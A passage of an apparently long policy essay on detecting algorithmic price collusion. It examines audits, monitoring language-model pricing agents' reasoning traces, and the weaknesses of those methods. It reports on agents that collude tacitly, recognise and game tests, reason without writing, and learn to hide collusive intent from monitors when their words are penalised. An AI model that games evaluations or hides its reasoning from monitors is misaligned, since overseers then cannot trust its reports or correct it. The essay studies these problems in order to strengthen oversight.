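Harrington suggests that firms could have their learning algorithms test themselves periodically and, where possible, prevent them from adopting an illegal rule at all. A self-test would be cheaper than an official inspection and could happen much more often. A firm whose agent reprices hourly could run the test every week.

Self-testing is unreliable when the firm controls every part of it. A manager who dislikes a result can change the simulated market and try again, or stop testing. If the software learns from the test results, it may learn to pass the test without becoming more competitive. Random audits could make such manipulation risky. The law could require firms to keep every self-test, including those they failed, and an inspector could repeat a few of them on the preserved version of the software. The inspector would then mainly check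 the firm's records, much as a financial auditor does.

Self-testing is currently recommended but not required. The CMA recommends that businesses audit the data and statistical methods behind their pricing where necessary. For language models, it suggests trying different prompt wordings and adding explicit instructions against collusion. Shoosmiths' *Algorithmic collusion* advises software suppliers to keep audit trails and allow independent review of data sources and model updates.

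Random audits are easier for large companies to handle. *Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) cites a CMA finding that automated pricing software is considered essential for Amazon sellers with annual revenue above $1 million, many of which are small businesses that bought the software from someone else. Suppose an audit costs a seller $50,000 in staff time and expert advice. If the seller has a 10% chance of being audited each year, the expected annual cost is $5,000, or 0.5% of revenue for a seller with $1 million and 0.005% for one with $100 million. The US bill exempts firms with less than $5 million in revenue from its duty to tell customers about pricing algorithms, but its audit clause has no such threshold.

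An authority could give small sellers a lower chance of selection and still estimate how common collusion is, by giving each small seller in the sample more weight. But if the yearly chance of an audit were 1%, a penalty would deter collusion only if it exceeded 111 times the yearly gain, and few small businesses could pay that much. Where many sellers use the same program, the supplier is a better target. It has the code and the records, and one inspection can cover thousands of customers, although the inspector would still need to sample how those customers had set up the program.

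## Reading a language model's reasoning for collusive intent

The logs of a language-model pricing agent contain written reasons for each price, which a Q-learning program never produces. Cartel investigators have long relied on letters and emails for the same kind of evidence. Researchers have begun to search agents' text for signs of collusion, but so far only in simulated markets. No competition authority appears to require firms to keep this text or hand it over.

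### What there is to read

In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, the agents wrote down their observations, thoughts, plans and insights in every round. Only the plans and insights went into their next prompt. A monitor can read all of this, along with the instructions the firm wrote.

The models write far too much reasoning for a person to read. The 42 main runs produced 25,200 replies, and the plans alone contained 88,419 sentences. Researchers have used four methods to find the relevant sentences.

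The simplest method is a keyword search. Fish and colleagues searched for "price war" or "pricing war" and found 239 sentences, so at most 1% of the plans mentioned the subject. A monitor who read ten plans at random would have had less than a one in ten chance of finding a mention. Keyword searches also produce false matches. When Garra searched for signs that agents had noticed a hidden penalty, "fine" matched "refine", and "regulat" matched a sentence about the market's self-regulation. That sentence also called "continued cooperation the most reliable strategy for profit maximization", which an antitrust monitor would have wanted to see, but the search found it by accident.

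Sentence classification sorts the matches by meaning. Software turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Fish and colleagues compared each of the 239 sentences with two sets of examples, one about avoiding a price war and the other about starting one, and 221 were closer to the first. The classifier correctly sorted all 14 sentences they tested it on, but eight of these were the examples that defined the two categories.

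Clustering requires no keywords. The same researchers grouped all the plan sentences into 20 clusters and had a language model describe each cluster in about four words. One cluster was about reducing production costs, which the agents could not do, so some of what an agent writes has no bearing on its prices.

A second language model can also read the reasoning. Lee and Park used one to extract causal claims, such as that a rival's price affects the agent's profit. They checked 40 traces by hand and found that 87% of the extracted claims were correct and that the second model had caught 93% of the claims present. It missed more claims in GPT-5's traces (8 of 59) than in those of a smaller model (1 of 69), usually because GPT-5 had described an indirect effect.

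### "Avoid a price war"

A monitor using any of these methods still has to decide what to look for. Under Harrington's definition, collusion requires a reward-punishment scheme, so the strongest evidence would be a written plan to respond to a rival's price cut with a cut and then return to a high price. Agents more often write that they want to avoid a price war, which a competitive seller could also sensibly write.

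The meaning of a statement about avoiding price cuts depends on the price at the time. In the logit market described earlier, neither of two sellers at the competitive price of 1.47 would gain from a cut, whether or not the other responded. At the monopoly price of 1.92, a cut would raise a seller's profit in the current round, so a seller that doesn't cut has a reason other than that round's profit. The statements below are invented.

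| Text in an agent's plan | Current price of both sellers | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Avoid a price war" | 1.47 | Ordinary prudence, since no cut would pay |
| "Avoid a price war" | 1.92 | The agent gives up a profitable cut because it expects retaliation |
| "Match any cut at once, then go back to 1.92 when they do" | 1.92 | A reward-punishment scheme |
| "Try 1.92 and see whether they follow" | 1.47 | An attempt to lead prices up, or an experiment |

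Even the second row describes only half of a collusive scheme, because an agent may fear retaliation from a rival that would never retaliate. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, pairs of patient agents explained their supracompetitive prices as a way to avoid destructive price wars. Keppo and colleagues treat such explanations as suggestive patterns, not as an account of how the model reached its price.

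Words that sound more incriminating can be just as misleading. When Garra deducted expected damages from agents' profits, the cluster most typical of the profit prompt was about maintaining "stable coordination" around $1.47, which is the competitive price. A monitor searching for talk of coordination would have flagged these agents even though they were doing no harm.

The two-way classification also puts some of the best evidence in the wrong category. Garra notes that many sentences in the "start a price war" group instead discussed an aggressive response or prepared for a war that a rival might begin. A plan to respond aggressively to a rival's price cut is the punishment half of a reward-punishment scheme, so a monitor who counted only sentences about avoiding a price war would miss it.

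### Whether the words go with higher prices

Fish and colleagues compared the text agents wrote under the two prompts. The profit prompt, which led to higher prices, produced 3.3 price-war sentences per thousand, against 2.1 for the undercutting prompt. About 60% of the avoidant sentences came from the profit prompt. In the clusters, agents with the profit prompt wrote more about keeping prices within a profitable range and reacting to the competitor, while agents with the undercutting prompt wrote more about undercutting and exploring.

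The pattern did not hold for the version of the undercutting prompt that favoured early profit. This version barely changed the average price, but it made agents' plans 1.8 times as likely to express concern about a price war. The plans expressed this concern at least as often as those written under the profit prompt, even though agents with the profit prompt charged much more. Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future, even to play it down, made the agents write more about it. A monitor who ranked the three prompts by how often the plans expressed this concern would have wrongly put the early-profit version first.

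Garra repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found 1,610 price-war sentences. Only 53.4% of them came from the profit prompt, although agents with the undercutting prompt priced below the competitive level on average. Sorting the sentences by meaning separated the prompts better, with 73.5% of the avoidant sentences coming from the profit prompt and 69.7% of the aggressive ones from the undercutting prompt. But only a little over half of the sentences were classified as avoidant, compared with 92% in the earlier study. Garra used a different model to set prices and different software to classify the sentences, so either could explain the difference.

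The same study reports fewer price-war sentences under all three of its interventions, with 503 under a warning about a regulator, 670 with the deducted damages and 160 with a random third seller. But the baseline total appears to cover 42 runs, and each of the others only 14. Per run, that would be about 38 sentences in the baseline, 36 with the warning, 48 with the damages and 11 with the third seller, so only the third seller produced a clear drop. The warning led some agents to write about antitrust compliance, but most runs with the profit prompt still ended above the competitive price.

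### Planting a plan

Words and prices could be correlated without the words affecting the prices, because the prompt might change each separately. Fish and colleagues tested whether the words had an effect by planting sentences in agents' plans. They took three avoidant sentences that agents with the profit prompt had written, one of which began "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". They reset all 42 runs to each of rounds 2 to 13, replaced one agent's plans with one of the sentences, erased its insights, and recorded the price it set. Doing this for each of the two agents and each sentence gave 3,024 prices to compare with the originals.

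Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices. The researchers then repeated the test with four sentences about undercutting, and prices fell by almost the same amount.

| Agents' prompt | Price change with a price-war sentence | Price change with an undercutting sentence | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit prompt | +0.020 | −0.050 | 0.070 |
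| Undercutting prompt | +0.058 | −0.025 | 0.083 |
| Both | +0.039 | −0.038 | 0.077 |

Erasing the insights could have changed prices by itself, as Fish and colleagues acknowledge. But they erased the insights in both tests, so the erasure cannot explain why prices rose in one and fell in the other. The last column is therefore better evidence than either of the other columns that the agents acted on what the sentences meant. A third test with a neutral sentence would have shown how much of each change came from the erasure.

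The difference is similar under both prompts, but with the profit prompt the original prices were already closer to those that followed a price-war sentence. This fits the researchers' view that the profit prompt makes agents wary of price wars even when they do not mention them.

A monitor could not fully confirm that view by reading the plans. If at most 1% of plans mention a price war, and such a plan raises the next price by 0.039, the direct effect on the average price is at most about 0.0004. The rest of the effect would have to come from other parts of the plans or from a tendency that the agents did not write down. The test also covers only the early rounds, when agents were still looking for a price, and measures only the next price. It shows that a written plan can change an agent's price, but not why prices were still high in round 300.

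Garra did not run a planting test because of its cost, so the DeepSeek results remain a correlation.

Asking an agent directly whether it would collude is unreliable. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, and it said it would not, although they had already found supracompetitive prices with the same family of models. They also cite Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024), who found that language models are unreliable at predicting how they would act in different situations.

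### Comparing stated and actual influences

Lee and Park asked whether an agent's reasoning trace is faithful, meaning that it matches what drives the agent's prices, and whether unfaithful agents are the ones that collude. They tested nine models in the standard logit market with two firms, and eight of those models with three. Each run lasted 300 rounds, and the two prompts resembled those of Fish and colleagues.

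For the two-firm market, a second model listed the influences that each agent described, such as the rival's price affecting the agent's own price. The researchers kept any influence that appeared in at least 5 of the 300 rounds. They then looked for influences in the recorded data, mainly with a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series improve a forecast of another. They scored how closely the two sets of influences matched, with 1 meaning a complete match.

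They measured intent separately. Word lists sorted each trace as competitive, cooperative or neutral. A price counted as competitive if it was clearly below the rival's previous price, cooperative if clearly above, and neutral otherwise. Let $s_k$ be the share of traces in category *k*, $b_k$ the share of prices, and $m_k$ the average of the two. The intent gap is

$$\frac12\sum_k s_k\log_2\frac{s_k}{m_k}+\frac12\sum_k b_k\log_2\frac{b_k}{m_k}$$

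which is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

The table averages the results over both prompts. The faithfulness score and the intent gap come from the two-firm market.

| Model | Index, two firms (published) | Index, two firms (corrected) | Index, three firms | Faithfulness score | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
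| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.69 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −1.29 | −0.68 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | −1.38 | – | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −1.66 | −0.59 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −2.90 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

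The corrected column is necessary because the published two-firm benchmarks are wrong. Lee and Park give the competitive and monopoly profits as 0.183 and 0.316, which leave out the product-difference parameter of 0.25. The correct values are 0.223 and 0.337. On the published scale, two firms at the competitive price would score 0.30 instead of 0, and two at the monopoly price would score 1.16, which is also the highest score in any round of the data. The three-firm benchmarks are about right. The correction also changes an earlier comparison. With it, adding a third seller clearly lowered the index only for Sonnet 4.5, while GPT-5's hardly changed.

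Lee and Park found no significant relationship between collusion and faithfulness. With two firms, the rank correlation across the nine models was −0.30 (p = 0.43), and with three, the correlation was 0.25 (p = 0.083). Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, had one of the lowest faithfulness scores, while GPT-5 had the highest and also charged supracompetitive prices. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring reasoning cannot serve as a standalone safeguard, though their title makes the stronger claim that it "cannot detect collusion".

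### What failed in the nine-model study

The title overstates what the experiment showed. No monitor was given the traces and asked to identify the colluding agents, so the study has no detection or false-alarm rates. It tested whether a mismatch between words and behaviour can serve as a warning sign, and found that it can't. A monitor looking for collusive intent would examine the content of the words instead.

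The results are more encouraging on that measure. According to Lee and Park, the Claude models priced cooperatively when they stated cooperative intent, and a regulator could have identified the coordination from their reasoning alone. The six open models' traces contained no cooperative language, and all six earned less than the competitive profit in the two-firm market on the corrected scale. A crude rule that flags cooperative language would have caught the worst offender and none of these six. It is unclear whether the rule would have flagged GPT-5, because the paper neither counts cooperative statements nor quotes the traces.

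Recalculating from the published scores also gives a rank correlation between collusion and faithfulness of +0.50, not −0.30, though neither figure is significant with nine models. Without Sonnet 4.5, the recalculated correlation would be 0.95. The paper does not test the relationship between collusion and the intent gap, but it is strong, and more collusive models tended to have smaller gaps (rank correlation −0.80, p about 0.01). In the three-firm market, the published p-value treats all 48 runs as independent. If each of the eight models counted as one observation, a correlation of 0.25 would have a p-value of about 0.55.

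The categories are too crude for these figures to prove that reading for intent works. If two firms both hold the monopoly price, their prices count as neutral in every round because they match. Prices below cost would count as cooperative whenever one firm charged clearly more than the other had. So a small intent gap may mean only that an agent wrote neutral text while its prices stayed flat.

Flat prices also distort the faithfulness score. In one run with three firms, Sonnet 4.5's prices rose nearly to the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there. Its traces mentioned every competitor, but once prices stop moving, a Granger test has almost no variation to detect an influence from. An agent that colludes successfully can look unfaithful even if it describes its reasons accurately. In the two-firm market, the score also includes links such as the effect of price on sales, which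 come from the demand formula. An agent can describe those correctly without revealing anything about its motives.

The scores also depend on the cut-off for stated influences. When Lee and Park counted only influences that appeared in at least 20% of rounds, GPT-5's score dropped from 0.94 to 0.77, and Qwen-2.5 14B scored slightly higher. In one three-firm GPT-5 run, all six possible links appeared in both the traces and the prices. By the paper's formula, that run should score 1, but the paper reports 0.68.

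The ranking of models is also uncertain because most had only three runs per prompt. With three firms and the profit prompt, Sonnet 4.5's index averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.69, so the true average could easily be zero. The published instructions also omit the cost of making the product, which may be why some small models sold at a loss. Their low prices and lack of cooperative language could both come from being bad at pricing rather than from competing.

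To test monitoring properly, researchers would give readers the traces from many runs but not the prices, ask them which agents were colluding, and compare their answers with the results of forced price cuts. This comparison would give Harrington's likelihood ratio for this kind of monitoring. None of the three text studies included such a test.

### A trace as evidence of what people intended

Even a perfectly accurate reasoning trace would not be evidence of an agreement, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires a meeting of human minds. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech of May 2026, Daniel Glad, the US Justice Department's head of criminal antitrust enforcement, said that intent lies in the human decision to contribute to a pricing system and rely on it. He focused on what people knew and what they did with that knowledge. He added that he was not announcing a theory for bringing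 charges.

A trace could help to show what a manager knew. If an agent writes every week that it is holding its price because the competitor will follow, and the manager reads this and leaves it running, the manager knows why the price stays high. But the intention the trace would prove is not an offence, because US courts treat the same strategy as lawful conscious parallelism when a manager follows it personally without contacting the competitor.

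A model's reasoning traces would be much more useful in a case about a shared model. Glad describes two competitors that feed confidential data into the same model and follow its recommendations, each understanding that its data will shape the prices the other receives. Traces could show whether the model used one firm's data in its recommendations to the other, while emails and contracts could show what the firms understood. He adds that every query to a language-model pricing assistant leaves a log, so such a scheme may leave more records than a traditional cartel. Engineers and account managers who have seen the system could also come forward. In January 2026, Glad's division announced its first whistleblower reward, $1 million in a case about rigged bids in online car auctions.

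The prompt is often better evidence of intent than the trace, because a person wrote it. An instruction never to undercut a named competitor shows what the firm wanted, whatever the model later wrote. An owner who asked a chatbot whether it would collude and was reassured would have little protection if an agreement existed. Glad notes that even a lawyer's advice is no defence to a Sherman Act violation.

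It is uncertain how courts would treat any of this. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* reports that no court has yet tested criminal law on the use of pricing algorithms, and that a 2015 case involving them ended in a plea deal. In California, cooperative reasoning alone would not break the statute on common pricing algorithms. A reasoning trace could be relevant to a claim that one firm coerced another into following such an algorithm, but Cooley's *Navigating Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Software* (2026) notes that the statute does not define coercion.

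Keppo and colleagues argue that this matters little, because high prices harm consumers whatever caused them, and enforcement against tacit collusion targets conduct rather than thought. They are right about the harm, but existing cartel law depends on an understanding between people, so a statement that would convict a human conspirator may count for little when a model writes it.

### A trace as evidence of a pricing rule

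Under Harrington's proposed ban on reward-punishment schemes, a court would need to know only how the agent responds to rivals, not what anyone intended. The agent may have described those responses in its reasoning trace. For example, a plan to match every price cut and then return to the old price directly describes a prohibited rule.

Plans that an agent carries from round to round are stronger evidence of collusive intent than its other text. The plans are part of the input for the next price, much like the stored values in a Q-learning table, and the planting experiment shows that changing them changes the price. An explanation that isn't carried into the next round can influence only the price that follows it.

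The description still has to match the agent's behaviour. A tester could check this by combining two methods that researchers have used separately. The tester would restore a saved copy of the agent, insert a price cut by the rival, and see whether the agent retaliates as described in its plan. The tester would then delete the sentence about retaliation from the plan and repeat the trial. If the retaliation stops, the sentence was part of the pricing rule. If it continues, the rule lies elsewhere, perhaps in the prompt or the model itself, and the firm could not comply just by editing the agent's notes.

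Lee and Park suggest a similar check, in which the tester presents an agent with hypothetical moves by its competitor and compares the agent's prices with its stated reasoning. They warn that the check may fail if the agent recognises that it is being tested. Deleting text also cannot reveal reasoning that the agent never wrote or that its supplier keeps hidden.

Under a ban on supracompetitive prices, or an audit based on calibrated regret, a trace would be neither necessary nor sufficient to find a violation. An agent whose prices were too high would fail even if it wrote only about fair competition, and one that charged 1.47 would pass even if it wrote about cooperation. The text could still help the firm. Glad says a company cannot claim a serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works, and reading an agent's plans is an easy way to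 begin. A manager who finds a plan to punish price cuts can change the prompt and run the agent again before an inspector asks for the log.

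## Agents that behave differently when examined

An inspection of a pricing agent is useful only if the agent sets prices in the market the way it did during the inspection. This is uncertain because no test can cover every input. The agent can also behave differently because its owner built it to detect tests, because it changed after approval, or because it runs on a language model that recognized the test.

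### Software built to recognise the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product designed to behave differently when tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the cars detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Hartline and colleagues cite the scandal as a warning that a developer could hide the inputs on which a pricing program colludes.

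Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads with portable instruments. They could compare the readings with a legal limit in grams per mile. A competition authority has no such limit and would have to estimate the competitive price from costs it may not know.

Finding code that detects tests would be strong evidence of intent, because somebody wrote it and it has no purpose in an honest pricing program. The US Clean Air Act bans both excess emissions and devices that defeat emissions controls. A pricing law could likewise ban test detection, so prosecutors would not have to prove that prices were too high. Such a ban would work best on code that people write, because a neural network that behaves differently in tests may contain no separate part for an inspector to find.

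### Drift after approval

An approved program can also become collusive without anyone planning it. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs stopped charging high prices when they were paired with new rivals, but returned to them in less than a tenth of the original learning time. At one round every five minutes, relearning would take under ten months. A program that passed an audit in January, soon after a competitor had changed its software, could return to its old prices before the end of the year.

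Language-model agents can drift too. They carry notes from round to round, suppliers update the models, and an agent that restarts with empty notes may settle on a different price. With the undercutting prompt, 29% of Garra's runs ended above the competitive price. If a firm restarted such an agent every quarter and the restarts were independent, the chance of at least one run in a year ending above the competitive price would be about 75%, even with the same prompt and model.

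Hartline and colleagues suggest that the law could require algorithms to pass the data audit continually while in use. This handles drift better than a single approval does, but averaging over a long log can hide a recent change. In their two-seller market, seller 1's regret from colluding was about 0.006. If it colluded only in the last quarter of the log, its average regret would be about 0.0015, low enough to pass an audit with a target of 0.003. Auditing each quarter of the log separately would reveal the change, but each audit would have only a quarter of the data, and the method already needs very long logs.

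### Models that suspect a test

The direct evidence that language models recognise tests comes from outside pricing, mostly from research on safety and computer security. The UK AI Security Institute examines new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning, according to a summary of the findings on Ifeng Tech, a Chinese news site.

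Models are also good at spotting tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge 746 conversations and agent sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the US level within months. That matters here because several pricing experiments used DeepSeek models.

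Evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test behave differently because of it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post that its author calls very tentative, describes adding one line to a task, saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of attempts, down from 34%. The line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites weaker effects, including a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1% between the two settings.

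*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found, unexpectedly, that all six models studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating an objective for the evaluation changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct.

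If pricing agents work the same way, their prices in a test would depend on what they think the test is for. An agent might lower its prices if it suspects an antitrust inspection. But the usual prompt asks for long-run profit, so the agent may take a simulated market for a test of business skill and have reason to keep prices high. It might also charge more because it thinks the buyers are not real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe a comparable failure in a security test, where a model attacked real people and often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that they were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. By that standard, a firm could not excuse a failed collusion test by pointing out that its agent had recognised the simulator.

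No published study appears to have examined whether pricing agents recognise a collusion test. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told agents about oversight. Garra's warning about a regulator lowered prices under one prompt, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports that regulatory oversight reduced collusion among sellers in a simulated auction. Agents can evidently respond to oversight when a prompt mentions it, but it is unknown whether they would infer it from a table of prices and sales, which offers fewer clues than a conversation.

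Enforcement would be much less effective even if only some of the colluding algorithms recognised the test. The table below uses the earlier example of 2,000 algorithms, 100 of them collusive, and a test that catches 90% of colluders and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It assumes that colluders that recognise the test always pass. The last column assumes a 10% chance of an audit each year.

| Colluders that recognise the test | Colluders caught if all are tested | Innocent share of those flagged | Estimated share of colluders (true share 5%) | Minimum penalty, as a multiple of the yearly gain |
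|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 51% | 5.0% | 11.8 |
| 50% | 45 | 68% | 2.4% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 | 91% | 0.2% | 250 |

The fourth column is the most worrying for an authority. As recognition spreads, its own statistics would show collusion disappearing.

### Unwritten and controlled reasoning

If an agent suspects a test but doesn't write that down, its reasoning trace won't reveal the suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in their internal activity, regardless of what they write.

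Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. UK AISI measured this with mathematics problems. According to Ifeng Tech, without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A reward-punishment scheme needs far less reasoning, since matching a rival's price takes one comparison, so an agent could follow such a scheme without ever mentioning it.

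Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. That limit would offer little protection in pricing, where an agent may write only a few paragraphs per round. UK AISI gave the models it tested explicit instructions, and it has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, says that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

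OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. The researchers call measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor can catch a model, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. Earlier that year, in March, OpenAI had instead reported that models mostly failed to control their reasoning when asked, and that training after the initial stage made them worse at it.

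Reading an agent's reasoning is still worthwhile. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that it catches more misbehaviour than watching actions alone, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. But a clean trace is much weaker evidence of innocence than an incriminating one is of guilt, and Lee and Park found no significant relationship between collusion and faithful reasoning in pricing agents.

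### Penalising the words

A firm that finds talk of price wars in its agent's notes might try to remove such talk through training. Suppose the firm scores the agent on profit per round and deducts 0.20 whenever a monitor flags the text. In the logit market, an agent that charges the monopoly price and writes openly about avoiding a price war scores 0.137 (a profit of 0.337 less the penalty). An agent that charges the competitive price and writes nothing suspicious scores 0.223. The best score, 0.337, goes to an agent that charges the monopoly price and writes nothing suspicious. A larger penalty would not change this, because neutral wording avoids the penalty.

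Nobody appears to have run this experiment with pricing agents, but in 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI ran a similar one with a model that cheated on programming tasks. When they penalised it heavily for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without saying so. Merely deleting the words would probably achieve little either, since they had only a small direct effect on average prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment.

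The same selection can happen without training. If a manager shuts down every agent whose notes mention retaliation, any colluding agents that remain will be ones whose notes don't mention it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, warns that readable reasoning may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. This is a reason for competition policy to base penalties on agents' prices or their responses in tests, and to use their notes only to decide where to investigate. But firms would then have to keep notes that could embarrass them in court, and their lawyers would probably prefer agents that write less.

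### Unannounced tests and replayed histories

No country appears to require any of the following countermeasures for pricing algorithms.

An unannounced test stops a firm from installing a clean version of its software for the test, but causes some disruption. It does not hide the test from the software, because a simulated market looks the same whether or not the firm had notice. An authority could also send the live agent a false report that a rival has cut its price, but the agent would respond by setting a real price. In the logit market, if two firms charge 1.78 and one drops to 1.54 because of a false report, the other loses about 40% of its profit in that round and may retaliate. The test could start a price war between firms that had done nothing illegal.

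Testers can insert the price cut into a replay of the agent's real market history, so that no customer pays the resulting price. Almost all of the input is genuine, so the agent has much less evidence that it is being tested.

A test built from genuine records can still look like a test. Li and colleagues had a different model rewrite up to nine of the final messages in real conversations. Which model had written the original messages still explained 8 to 11% of the variation in how test-like the judges found the conversations. A tester should therefore replay an agent's notes only to the version that wrote them. A more basic limit is that a recorded rival cannot react. Once the agent charges a different price from the one it charged originally, the record no longer shows what would have happened next. A replay can reveal the first response to a price cut, but the tester also needs the rival's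 software to see whether prices climb back. The firm also has to store complete inputs, including confidential data.

### Comparing the test with the field

Researchers exposed Volkswagen by comparing how its cars behaved in the test with how they behaved in use. The same comparison works for pricing algorithms whatever the cause, since a hidden switch, drift and recognition of the test would all produce a gap between the prices in the simulator and the prices in the log. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI is starting to track this kind of gap directly for its safety evaluations.

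The comparison requires a manageable amount of data. Suppose an agent's prices have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the authority wants a 90% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.05, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It needs about 84 independent prices from the test and 84 from the field. But field prices are far from independent. If each depends on the previous one as strongly as Garra estimated for DeepSeek agents under the profit prompt (a coefficient of 0.919), the field sample must be about 24 times as large, or roughly 2,000 rounds. That is 12 weeks of hourly prices, far less than the data audit requires.

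A gap between an agent's behavior in a simulator and in the market is harder to interpret than to find, because costs, demand and rivals also differ between the two. Keppo and colleagues' agent, for example, scored from 0.07 to 0.73 depending on its rival. The tester would have to reproduce the firm's market closely enough to rule out these differences as the cause. An agent that colludes equally in both settings would show no gap, so the comparison can be used to check a passing result but cannot replace the test.

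### Preserved copies

Dated copies of the deployed system prevent last-minute substitutions and help with drift, but a copy will recognise a test just as well as the original. However, the tester can use copies to repeat a test with one thing changed, such as running identical markets with and without a statement that this is an antitrust test. If prices fall when the statement is present, the agent's behaviour depends on the test's apparent purpose, and a pass deserves little weight. If prices stay the same, the result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the agent may have recognised the test in both versions. Hsu and Arnesen found that merely mentioning an evaluation changed little, which suggests varying the stated purpose.

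If a model's weights are public, researchers can also look in its internal activity for signs that it recognizes it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which suppressing those signals changed how models behaved. For a rented model, only the supplier can do this. The supplier would also have to keep old versions available, which costs money and brings it no obvious benefit.

### Liability that does not depend on intent

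A law that requires intent to deceive would catch a firm that installs a hidden switch, but not one whose program drifts or whose model recognises a test, because nobody intended either. It would also give firms a reason to prefer software that nobody can read. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that, in general, AI systems that escape monitoring undermine accountability.

Under strict liability, the firm would have to give up its gains from collusion however they arose, even if its agent had passed a test. It could not profit from an agent that behaves well only under examination, so it would have a reason to monitor the prices its agent charges in practice, which it can do more cheaply than any authority. A court might still treat a pass as evidence of care when deciding on any penalty beyond repayment.

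Strict liability still requires measuring collusion, so an honest firm could have to pay because of an error about costs. Small sellers that rent an agent would bear the risk of a model they cannot inspect, unless the law or their contracts shifted some of that risk to the supplier. Some might go back to setting prices by hand, and their customers would lose any benefit from software that matched prices to costs and demand.
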